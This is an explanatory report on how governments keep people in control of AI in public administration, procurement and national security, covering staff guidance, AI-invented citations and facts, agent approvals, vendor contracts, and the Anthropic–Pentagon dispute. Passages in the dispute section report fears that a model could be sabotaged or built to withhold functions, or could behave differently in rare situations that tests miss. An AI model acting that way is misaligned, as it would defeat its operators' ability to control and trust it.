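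The Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* covers ordinary desk work in more detail. Staff must always review generated content, even when the tool seems reliable. They can compare it with trusted sources or ask a colleague with expertise. If they can't confirm its quality, they shouldn't use it. Staff who draft an email or briefing note with AI must tell management. Staff can use AI to brainstorm about policy, but not to recommend, make or interpret it.

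Canada's directive on automated decisions also covers summaries that help an officer decide a case, so the official in the example would need much more than a careful read-through.

In Australia, the duties on agencies are firmer than the advice to staff. The Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and binds most central agencies, though not defence or the intelligence services. The government's digital agency, DTA (2026), says each agency must keep an internal register of the AI uses the policy covers, name an accountable owner for each and assess its impact before deployment. The first new requirement began in June 2026. The rest are due this month and include compulsory training for all staff and a process for handling AI incidents, according to the Australian Government's *Preparedness and operations*. But agencies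 are told only that they "should consider" applying the guidance on public generative AI tools.

The Australian Government's guidance *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* covers employees, contractors and consultants. They must check outputs for accuracy, fairness and bias, and stay accountable for what they use. Generative AI "must not make final decisions on government advice, services or outputs".

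The United States has no single equivalent. M-25-21 gave each agency 270 days, until the end of December 2025, to write its own policy on generative AI. The table includes the Pentagon's 2026 instruction on software because it is unusually specific about code, though it isn't one of those policies.

| | Britain | Canada | Australia | Pentagon (code only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A person, for high-risk decisions | The user, or an expert colleague | The user | A person, for security- and safety-critical changes |
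| What they check | Accuracy and possible harm | Facts, context, bias and copyright | Accuracy, fairness and bias | Security, safety, logic and licences |
| What they record | Review stages, data source and system | Important decisions and quality checks | Agency's register of AI uses | Models, versions and significant datasets |
| Who answers for a mistake | Depends on the organization's own policies | The user, under existing law and policy | The user; senior staff oversee fixes | Developers and their teams |

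The penalties mostly come from other rules. In Canada, for instance, putting personal information into a public chatbot is an unlawful disclosure. Lawyers also have professional duties. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg Law report, says the US Justice Department's ethics office found that two department lawyers broke conduct rules by misusing AI. One made false statements to a court about the misuse. Both could eventually lose their right to practise.

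### Should staff disclose that they used AI?

Canada requires staff to tell management when they use generative AI, which gives the next reader a reason to check the work. Australia's Department of Finance has a narrower rule, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. Its staff must disclose AI use when the content significantly influences a decision, could be mistaken for human work or hasn't been checked by a subject expert. They don't have to disclose routine drafting or summarizing that they have reviewed and approved themselves.

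The exemption avoids a lot of pointless labelling, such as on a team lunch invitation that AI tidied up. But it relies on the author's own judgment that the work was routine and the review good enough. If the official missed the back pay, his manager would receive a summary with nothing to show that a chatbot wrote it.

### Deloitte's false references

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department on the computer system that penalizes job seekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. One was a book supposedly by his colleague, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in *Amato*, the case that helped end Robodebt.

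In October the department posted a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

The report passed through both Deloitte and the department before publication, and neither caught false references that anyone could have tested by searching for the title. A reader judging whether the recommendations make sense has little reason to look up a footnote, and a false one looks just like a real one. Rudge had the advantage of knowing the field. The department's defence is partly reasonable, since a recommendation can be right even if one of its footnotes is wrong, but a department that hasn't checked the sources can't tell which recommendations still have support.

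Other governments have had the same problem. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a study of health care staff shortages, prepared for a Canadian province, that attributed several fake papers to real researchers. By June 2026, *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) had collected five cases of AI-generated text or citations in official or quasi-official documents.

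Checking references is useful whether or not AI wrote them, because a reviewer who tries to open a nonexistent source will find the problem. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the US health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that don't exist. A nonexistent citation doesn't prove that AI wrote it, since people can invent sources too.

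### The football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025 a safety panel in Birmingham advised that no supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend its match at Aston Villa the following month. West Midlands Police had recommended this. After public criticism, the panel asked the force for a written report so that it could consider the question afresh on 24 October.

The report said that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the police inspectorate's letter to the home secretary, traced the claim to a search using Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Evidence seen by Parliament's Home Affairs Committee suggested that nobody had authorized the use of Copilot.

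The false match got past several people who could have stopped it:

1. A staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.
2. The commander who prepared the report didn't put all its material through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence had no part in it.
3. The most senior level of the force approved the report.
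4. The safety panel, which included several public bodies, did not challenge the police evidence enough.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, then gave Parliament two wrong explanations. In December he attributed the error to "social media scraping". In January he attributed it to a Google search and said the force did not use AI. He corrected this six days later. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that he didn't intend to mislead anyone, because his staff hadn't told him about Copilot. It criticizes him for not finding out, and the force for failing to do "even basic due diligence".

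The invented match first appeared in the report eight days after the panel's decision, so it did not cause the ban. But the committee found that a police letter of 10 October, before the decision, also contained questionable claims, some of them from an AI search. Cooke blamed confirmation bias. Officers already thought that Maccabi's supporters were unusually dangerous, and they exaggerated the evidence from several sources, including a meeting with Dutch police. False information from AI was easier to accept because it fitted that view.

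Checking a fixture list would have exposed the error in about a minute, but each person who approved the report could assume that someone earlier had done so. Canada's guide includes editing a draft that will go through further approvals as an example of a low-risk use. That's sensible if someone at a later stage checks the facts, but in Birmingham the extra approvals mainly made a false claim look official.

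In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) said it was investigating five people over this case. It is investigating Guildford (who has left the force), a senior officer and the staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

In late 2024 about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the Government Digital Service reported that, by their own estimates, they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

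Suppose an official uses AI to write a briefing note with 12 factual claims, and needs three minutes to find the source for each. Checking takes 36 minutes, which is ten minutes more than the average daily saving. AI could still be worthwhile, because the note might have taken much longer to write by hand, but a trial can show this only if it counts the time spent checking. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't shorten the check much, because the official still has to look at all 12 claims to find any errors.

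Officials can therefore save time most safely on tasks where mistakes matter least, such as writing an invitation to colleagues, which needs only a quick read. Advice to a minister needs sources. In its guide, the Government of Canada tells staff not to use generative AI "when factual accuracy or data integrity is needed". Taken literally, this would rule out most briefing notes, yet the guide also allows AI-drafted briefing notes as long as the content is accurate. The most practical way to reconcile the two is for officials to collect the facts themselves and have the tool help with the wording, so that they know where each fact came from before they start checking.

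### When AI carries out the task

The rules described so far assume that someone can read an AI system's output before it is used. An *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using other software, can remove that opportunity. If an official tells an agent to record a claimant's new address, recalculate her housing benefit and write to her, it may change the record, adjust the payment and send the letter before anyone has read the output.

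It seems best to let the agent read files and prepare drafts freely, but to require the official's approval before it sends, pays, publishes or deletes anything. Approving every step would restore the pause, but a task with 40 steps could need 40 approvals, and the official would soon click through them without checking. Approving only the finished task may be too late, because a letter can't be recalled once it is sent. The approval box should show whose record the agent used and what the agent is about to change. If the box shows only "Send letter?", the official won't see that the agent opened the file of another woman with the same name.

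Current staff rules only partly fit this arrangement. Read literally, Australia's ban on final decisions about "outputs" would stop a public AI tool from sending the letter by itself. Britain's Playbook is more flexible about chatbots and other tools that have to respond instantly. Where nobody can review a response in time, it requires officials to test the system fully before launch, check the live tool regularly, and give users a way to report problems and prompt a human review. These controls could work for an agent that answers questions about office hours, but if an agent wrongly changed someone's benefits, the user could report it only after the harm had happened.

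### Where the Pentagon keeps a person

A US Defense Department instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The department treats all AI-generated code as "unverified input", which must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as code written by hand. Reviewers check for security vulnerabilities, subtle bugs and licence problems before adding the code to a program.

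Developers remain fully accountable for code they generate or modify with AI. They must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. These records are more useful than a label saying only that AI was used, because if a model later turns out to produce a particular kind of flaw, the department can find the programs that might contain it.

An agent could still produce more code than a person can properly review before approving it. If it rewrote 20,000 lines of critical code overnight and a careful reviewer read 300 lines an hour, the review would take about 67 hours. The team would have to wait, add reviewers or break the change into smaller parts. Otherwise the person who signs would be approving the test results and not the code. The safeguard also depends heavily on what the team counts as critical, because a display setting that seems harmless can hide a warning.

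The human role is less clear in the Pentagon's plan for classified information. In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small pilot to start within six months, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The pilot will use an Air Force system called ACME. If it succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which first determine how sensitive a piece of information is. The department has historically reserved these decisions for specially designated officials.

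The phrase "authoritative reference" in Feinberg's memorandum could describe either a database of decisions those officials have made, which AI helps staff find and apply, or a system whose own classifications count as the decisions. Only the first design keeps a person making the judgments.

The case for automation is strong. In its notice to industry, the Air Force blamed the manual process for high error rates and frequent over-classification, and put the backlog of paper documents at about 140 million pages. One person reading a page a minute would need about 1,300 working years to read them all. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that most of the information probably isn't very sensitive. He worried that the system might mislabel sensitive information and that nobody would catch the mistake before the department shared it.

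Officials could check a random 1 per cent of the pages in about 13 working years, which is feasible for a team and would give a good estimate of the error rate. But if the system got one page in a thousand wrong, it would mislabel 140,000 pages, and the sample would contain only about 1,400 of them. To catch more of the dangerous errors, the department would need to choose the most sensitive subjects beforehand and have a designated official read every page on them.

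## How procurement contracts allocate human control

Most oversight rules bind the agency, and the vendor owes the agency only what their contract and the law on vendors require. For example, M-25-21 requires a benefits agency that rents a fraud model to monitor the model, explain its risks and provide suitable human oversight, but the agency can do very little of this without the vendor's help.

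To monitor the model, the agency needs a record of every score and of what staff did with it, which may be stored on the vendor's servers. To explain a score to someone whose payments stopped, the agency has to know which facts counted against that person, but the vendor may treat this as a trade secret, as the German credit agency SCHUFA did. To stop the model safely, the agency needs a control that pauses the model's letters without shutting down payments to everyone else. It also needs advance notice of updates, because its test results apply only to the version it tested.

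An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. If it asks for terms on human control later, the vendor can charge for them or refuse.

### M-25-22, from planning to closeout

The main American instructions are in M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the budget office's companion to M-25-21. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that they renew or extend after that date. It doesn't cover the intelligence agencies, AI for national security systems, or common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. It also doesn't cover AI that a contractor chooses to use for other work, though agencies must consider whether to require contractors to disclose this.

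During planning, officials from different fields, such as purchasing, privacy and civil rights, list the risks and make a first judgment of whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses. A footnote defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision, while M-25-21 requires only that the output be "a principal basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a buyer who relied on the footnote would classify fewer tools as high-impact. M-25-21 should prevail because the footnote attributes its definition to that memorandum.

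In the solicitation, the agency tells bidders, when practicable, that it expects a high-impact use. It must also tell them what documentation it will require, such as enough information to complete the impact assessment. Asking is easiest at this stage because the agency can still choose another vendor if a bidder won't explain its model.

**Award.** Before choosing, the agency must test the products on offer as far as practicable. M-25-22 then lists terms for the contract, some of them much firmer than others:

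| Contract term | Force in M-25-22 |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses | Required |
| Agency can regularly monitor performance and risks | Required |
| Vendor gives access and time for independent tests | Required, unless the vendor does the testing under close supervision |
| Vendor monitors the system and corrects unacceptable behaviour | Encouraged |
| Vendor restores the old version if a new one performs badly | Encouraged |
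| Vendor gives notice before adding AI features | Agencies "should consider" it |
| Reject button, reviewer's screen, log of overrides | Not mentioned |

The testing terms are the most useful for oversight. In its own evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined, and the vendor shouldn't have access to that data, since it could then tune the model to pass. Suppose the agency keeps 2,000 old cases whose correct outcomes it knows. The current model gets 80 wrong and the vendor's new version gets 180 wrong. If the agency scores 50,000 people a month, the update would add about 2,500 wrong scores a month, far more than investigators could find by reading files. The required terms would let the agency discover this, but it could insist on going back to the old version only if the contract also included the optional term.

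During the contract, the agency must monitor the system for new risks to privacy and civil rights. Where practicable, it should also collect feedback from users and decide in advance what would make it stop using the system. Caseworkers are a good source of this feedback because they may notice a repeated mistake, such as the model wrongly flagging back pay, long before the error rate changes.

**Closeout.** When a contract ends, the agency and vendor should settle what data the agency keeps, in what format and for how long. M-25-22 presents this as protection against *lock-in*, where switching vendors costs too much. These terms also affect human control, because an agency that can't afford to switch will hesitate to shut the system off, and one that loses its logs can't review decisions that people appeal a year later.

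The main weakness is in the last row of the table. The contract requires human oversight only through the general promise to comply with the minimum practices, and M-25-21 leaves the agency to decide what oversight is suitable. A vendor could deliver a screen that shows a risk score and an "approve" button, and argue that the agency never asked for the wage records. M-25-22 also sets no penalty for a breach, so the agency has to rely on the remedies in its contract and in general procurement law, such as demanding a fix or ending the contract. The OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, still listed M-25-22 as current guidance in May 2026.

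### Model clauses in the EU and Australia

European and Australian buyers can start from existing model clauses. In March 2025, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated its voluntary model clauses for AI, which have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version closely follows the AI Act, and its human-oversight clause makes the supplier responsible for designing a system that people can oversee effectively, in proportion to the risk. An agency that adopts this version now can hold a vendor to that standard by contract before the Act's own duties begin in December 2027.

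The European clauses are an attachment that leaves payment, liability and governing law to the main agreement, so an agency's remedy for poor oversight tools depends on that agreement. If it caps the vendor's liability at one month's fee, breaching the oversight clause may cost the vendor less than building the required tools.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model clauses for agencies to insert into larger contracts. Some cover buying an AI system, and others cover hiring a supplier that uses AI in its work. The latter suit a case like Deloitte's report with false references, where the department was buying advice rather than software. Again, the surrounding contract largely determines what the agency can recover.

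A buyer can strengthen oversight clauses by tying payment to something it can measure. For example, the contract could require the vendor to supply the override log within five working days and cut the monthly fee for each day it is late. This requirement is easier to enforce than a promise of "effective" oversight, because the two sides would have to argue about what "effective" means.

### The General Services Administration's clause

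The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing programs across the US government, is trying to write one standard clause for AI contracts. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. Contractors would have had to identify any AI system they used in performing the contract, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026), and GSA could have added the clause to existing contracts. The draft would also have given the government a licence to use the AI for any lawful purpose, so vendors could not have prohibited lawful uses they objected to.

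GSA published that draft on 6 March 2026 and a much-revised one on 17 June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins 2026). Industry had objected to the first version's scope and questioned whether companies could comply with it. The new version applies only where a large language model processes government data, according to PilieroMazza, another law firm, but its duties are more detailed.

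The revised clause is mainly about data, though part of it could help with oversight. According to Alston & Bird, it counts everything the model generates under the contract as government data, which an auditor would need to recheck 1,000 recommendations. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) discusses changes that include a trade-secret exemption from the duty to supply documentation. A broad exemption could leave an agency with all of the model's outputs but no explanation of them. The alert also mentions giving vendors written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government ends a contract for cause. This is fair to vendors but slow if a faulty model is still stopping payments.

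GSA planned a public listening session for 14 July and does not appear to have adopted a final clause since, so neither draft is binding yet.

### "Any lawful use" at the Pentagon

The Pentagon had already made the same demand of its own suppliers. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

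The wording removes the vendor's limits but keeps the legal ones. The department's policies can still require human judgment over a weapon, as Directive 3000.09 does, but the department writes those policies itself.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would not accept the new term in full. The fullest account of what happened is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

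These limits were only written promises. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department was using Claude, so it might never have known if an officer had broken them.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as part of a wider deployment. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, traded emails and draft wording for three months. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

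Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier to protect its systems from sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. This second threat implied that the company was essential, which is hard to reconcile with labeling it a danger.

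Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

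### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on supply chain risk in national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Latest ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
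| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism and gave it no chance to respond first | The Pentagon had enough reason to see Claude as a security risk |
| Effect | Blocks that designation, Hegseth's wider boycott and several agencies' enforcement of Trump's order | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it out of defence work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence thin. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. But by August no one disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that a future version might arrive already sabotaged. Lin noted that the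 department and outside cloud companies test each new model before using it, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would be insufficient.

The appeals court took that risk more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national security functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

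The Pentagon faces the same update problem as the benefits agency, with higher stakes. It can test a new version, but tests can miss behaviour that a model shows only in rare situations. This risk supports the majority's position, but it applies to every vendor's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box". Anthropic differed from other vendors in that the department no longer trusted it. Lin thought the distrust came mainly from the company's public statements, while the appeals court accepted it as a judgment about security.

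At the oral argument in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao both stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had made nearly the same point in arguing that a person should stay in control of lethal force.

The rulings can coexist because they concern different statutes. Defence contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but Hegseth can't forbid them to use it elsewhere. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.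 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court decided whether a vendor may insist on human control. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose another vendor, and her order doesn't require it to accept any vendor's restrictions. The appeals court dealt with the department's power to exclude a supplier and did not order Anthropic to sell Claude without limits.

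### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and published some of the wording. The agreement allows use of the system for all lawful purposes, but says the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

The two companies' terms might lead to the same result in ordinary use. Suppose the department wants a model to choose targets for a group of drones, and its policy requires a person to approve each strike. Both contracts would then require that approval. OpenAI's wording adds a contractual promise to follow the rules, but its limit depends on the department's policy and would no longer apply if the department changed that policy to let the drones strike without approval. Anthropic wanted a limit that the department couldn't change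 without the company's agreement, so its limit would still apply.

OpenAI's agreement reportedly also included a technical "safety layer". In an internal memo quoted in the California order, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor on the day his own company lost the Pentagon's business, so his remark isn't strong evidence that the layer is useless. Unlike a usage policy, a technical control can block a request when it happens. It is also closer to what the Pentagon says it fears, which is a supplier's design choice that stops a system from working during an operation.

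### Who may insist on human control?

The Pentagon's first argument is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can forbid a use of AI, and courts can hear challenges to it, but the public can't vote out a company's chief executive. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said in April that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the Pentagon, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A supplier also lacks the classified information that might justify an operation, and its executives aren't accountable for soldiers who die if a system refuses to work.

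Another argument against vendors' bans is that they are hard to apply in practice. An officer may not know whether a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" covers a ship's defences firing automatically at an approaching crewed boat, and can't wait for lawyers to decide. If several vendors each had their own list of forbidden uses, a commander would also have to know which model was inside each tool.

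Michael's most serious allegation was that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Still, the Pentagon had good reason to refuse that arrangement, because even an occasional phone call would put someone in the loop who has no military authority and can't be court-martialled for a bad decision.

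Anthropic's case starts from the developer's knowledge of its product. A model may perform badly at a lawful use. No statute limits how often a model may mistake a farmer with a shovel for a man with a rifle, and the people who trained it are well placed to know how it fails. Similarly, a manufacturer that believes its crane will collapse above ten tonnes should be able to refuse to sell it for lifting fifteen, and the customer can buy from someone who disagrees.

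Anthropic's other argument was that the law may be out of date. An agency might lawfully obtain millions of scattered records about Americans, and in the past the labour of reading them limited what it could learn. A model could assemble them into a profile of each person. Congress had not yet considered this use, but Anthropic did not want to treat that as a reason to supply it. The company also said repeatedly that it would help the department move to another vendor.

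The two arguments differ in force. The reliability argument is technical, and the parties could settle it with evidence, for instance by agreeing on tests a model must pass before it directs a weapon. The surveillance argument is a judgment about what the law should be, and elected officials have a much stronger claim to decide that. Even so, a private company doesn't normally have to help with something just because officials have decided it is lawful.

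The two positions are compatible as long as the government can decide what it will do, the supplier can decide what it will sell, and either can walk away. They stop being compatible when the department depends so heavily on one supplier that a refusal works like a veto, a danger that NSPM-11 now directs agencies to guard against. The same is true when the government punishes a refusal so severely that other suppliers are afraid to refuse. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process.

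A vendor's contract clause is also a weak way to ensure that a person approves the use of lethal force. Anthropic couldn't see whether the Pentagon was obeying its limits, outsiders had no right to enforce them, and when Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use", the Pentagon could replace Claude with a model whose maker had accepted that term. Congress would have to pass a law to require a person's approval whichever model the Pentagon buys, as Senator Kelly's provision in the defence bill is meant to do.

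## The 2024 US national security AI framework and its repeal

For about 19 months, the US government's written limits on military and intelligence AI applied regardless of which company supplied the model. President Biden issued these limits on 24 October 2024 in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a companion framework. President Trump rescinded both documents on 5 June 2026 through NSPM-11, and by early December his administration had not published detailed rules to replace them.

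### Why national security systems have their own rules

M-25-21 and its predecessor exclude *national security systems*. Federal law defines these as systems used for intelligence work, code-breaking, commanding troops, weapons and other functions critical to a military or intelligence mission, plus any system that has to stay classified. An ordinary payroll system doesn't count. M-25-21 could therefore cover Homeland Security's use of a face-matching model at an airport gate but not its use of the same model in a classified intelligence unit.

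The split partly reflects who oversees each kind of system. Congress made the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the heads of the agencies that run national security systems responsible for securing them, while the budget office oversees civilian systems. Some civilian safeguards also don't suit secret work. For example, an intelligence agency can't publish a full list of its AI uses, or notify a suspected spy and offer an appeal.

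Under the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), either the civilian memorandum or the framework itself covered every federal use of AI. Biden had ordered the work in his October 2023 executive order on AI, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). His officials told reporters that the rules, besides restraining agencies, would give them access to the latest and most powerful AI, according to PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies*.

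### Prohibited, high-impact and personnel uses

| Category | What put a use in it | Examples | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | The agency's intent or purpose | Tracking people solely for exercising constitutional rights | Not use AI for it |
| High-impact | Output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks | Labelling someone a suspected terrorist | Follow the minimum practices |
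| Affecting federal personnel | Output is a significant basis for a decision about a service member, employee or person with a job offer | Promotion, dismissal, medical diagnosis | Follow the minimum practices and extra safeguards |

Five of the nine prohibitions protected people from particular kinds of harm, such as unlawful discrimination or software that guesses their religion from their face. The other four concerned human involvement. Agencies could not use AI to:

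- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by the trained staff responsible for the estimates
- "render a final determination" of someone's immigration classification
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning the reader
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions

These four rules required very different amounts of human work. An official had to make the final immigration decision, but an intelligence report could go out with no human analysis if it carried a warning. The words "intent or purpose" also left a gap, because an agency whose officers approved every immigration recommendation within ten seconds could have said that it never meant to let the software decide.

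The high-impact category used the same "principal basis" test as the civilian rules but had a wider presumption. AI was presumed to be high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of a listed activity. Calling an AI score advisory would have been less likely to keep a system out of this category, because an advisory score can still influence the outcome. The list included real-time biometric tracking for military or police action, some work with dangerous biological materials, and intelligence analysis produced solely by AI. Directive 3000.09 continued to govern weapons.

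### The minimum practices

Suppose an intelligence agency had a model that compared travel and phone records and flagged 300 people a month as suspected terrorists, and border officers then stopped them. Under the framework, the agency would have had to weigh the model's benefits against its risks, test it in realistic conditions and, where practicable, get an evaluation from someone outside the development team. It would also have had to look for unlawful discrimination, train analysts on how this model fails, take steps against automation bias, and give staff a safe way to report misuse.

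The framework required agencies to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight of AI-based decisions or actions". Because "and/or" allowed oversight alone, this was nearly as loose as the "suitable" oversight in M-25-21, and a supervisor watching monthly totals could have satisfied it. But agencies also had to make someone clearly accountable for the decisions and set up a process for getting senior approval, and an inspector could check for both.

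Federal personnel got more protection than anyone else. If AI contributed to a decision against a soldier or civil servant, the agency had to tell them, as far as other law and policy allowed, and offer a human review where practicable. The framework required neither for a traveller whom an AI model wrongly flagged. This was partly for secrecy, since a notice could warn a real terrorist, but it left the people with the most to lose entirely dependent on reviewers who would never contact them.

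### Waivers and reports

An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice, but not a prohibition, for a particular system after consulting the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials. The chief AI officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously impede critical operations, or do "exceptionally grave damage to national security". A waiver lasted up to a year and was renewable. The department head and the president's national security adviser had to be told within three days, whereas civilian agencies have 30 days to tell the budget office.

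The public would have learned much less than officials. Departments had to publish the total number of waivers each year but not what they were for, so outsiders could not have told whether a waiver covered a translation tool or a model that flags terrorism suspects. Agencies sent their inventories of high-impact uses to the national security adviser, and privacy officers had to write annual reports with as much unclassified material as possible. The framework did not give anyone a right to sue.

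Agencies had 180 days to start following the practices, until 22 April 2025. By then Trump had been president for three months.

### Human control of nuclear decisions

The framework's nuclear rule covered actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" matters because a president could personally make the decision based on a false missile warning that no human had checked. Congress passed a narrower rule in December 2024, in section 1638 of that year's defence authorization law. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's nuclear decisions, meaning that people must act to carry out the order. The section sets no penalty. Since the framework's repeal, it is probably the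 clearest public rule on the subject.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, is stricter. The Arms Control Association reported that the draft would categorically prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A bipartisan group in Congress had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee did not include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Under the draft, a president would still make the launch decision but could be choosing among strike plans whose targets an AI model had selected.

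Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026). On 23 July the Senate withdrew the motion to take up the bill (BillTrack50, 2026), and the ban does not appear to have become law since.

### What NSPM-11 put in their place

NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but the White House had issued the framework to carry out NSM-25, so the phrase almost certainly covers it. The new policy has four pillars:

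- **Adoption:** agencies remove unnecessary barriers and get the most advanced models to staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they use commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own when those won't do.
- **Assurance:** they make sure that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads answer for protecting civil liberties.

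| Subject | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
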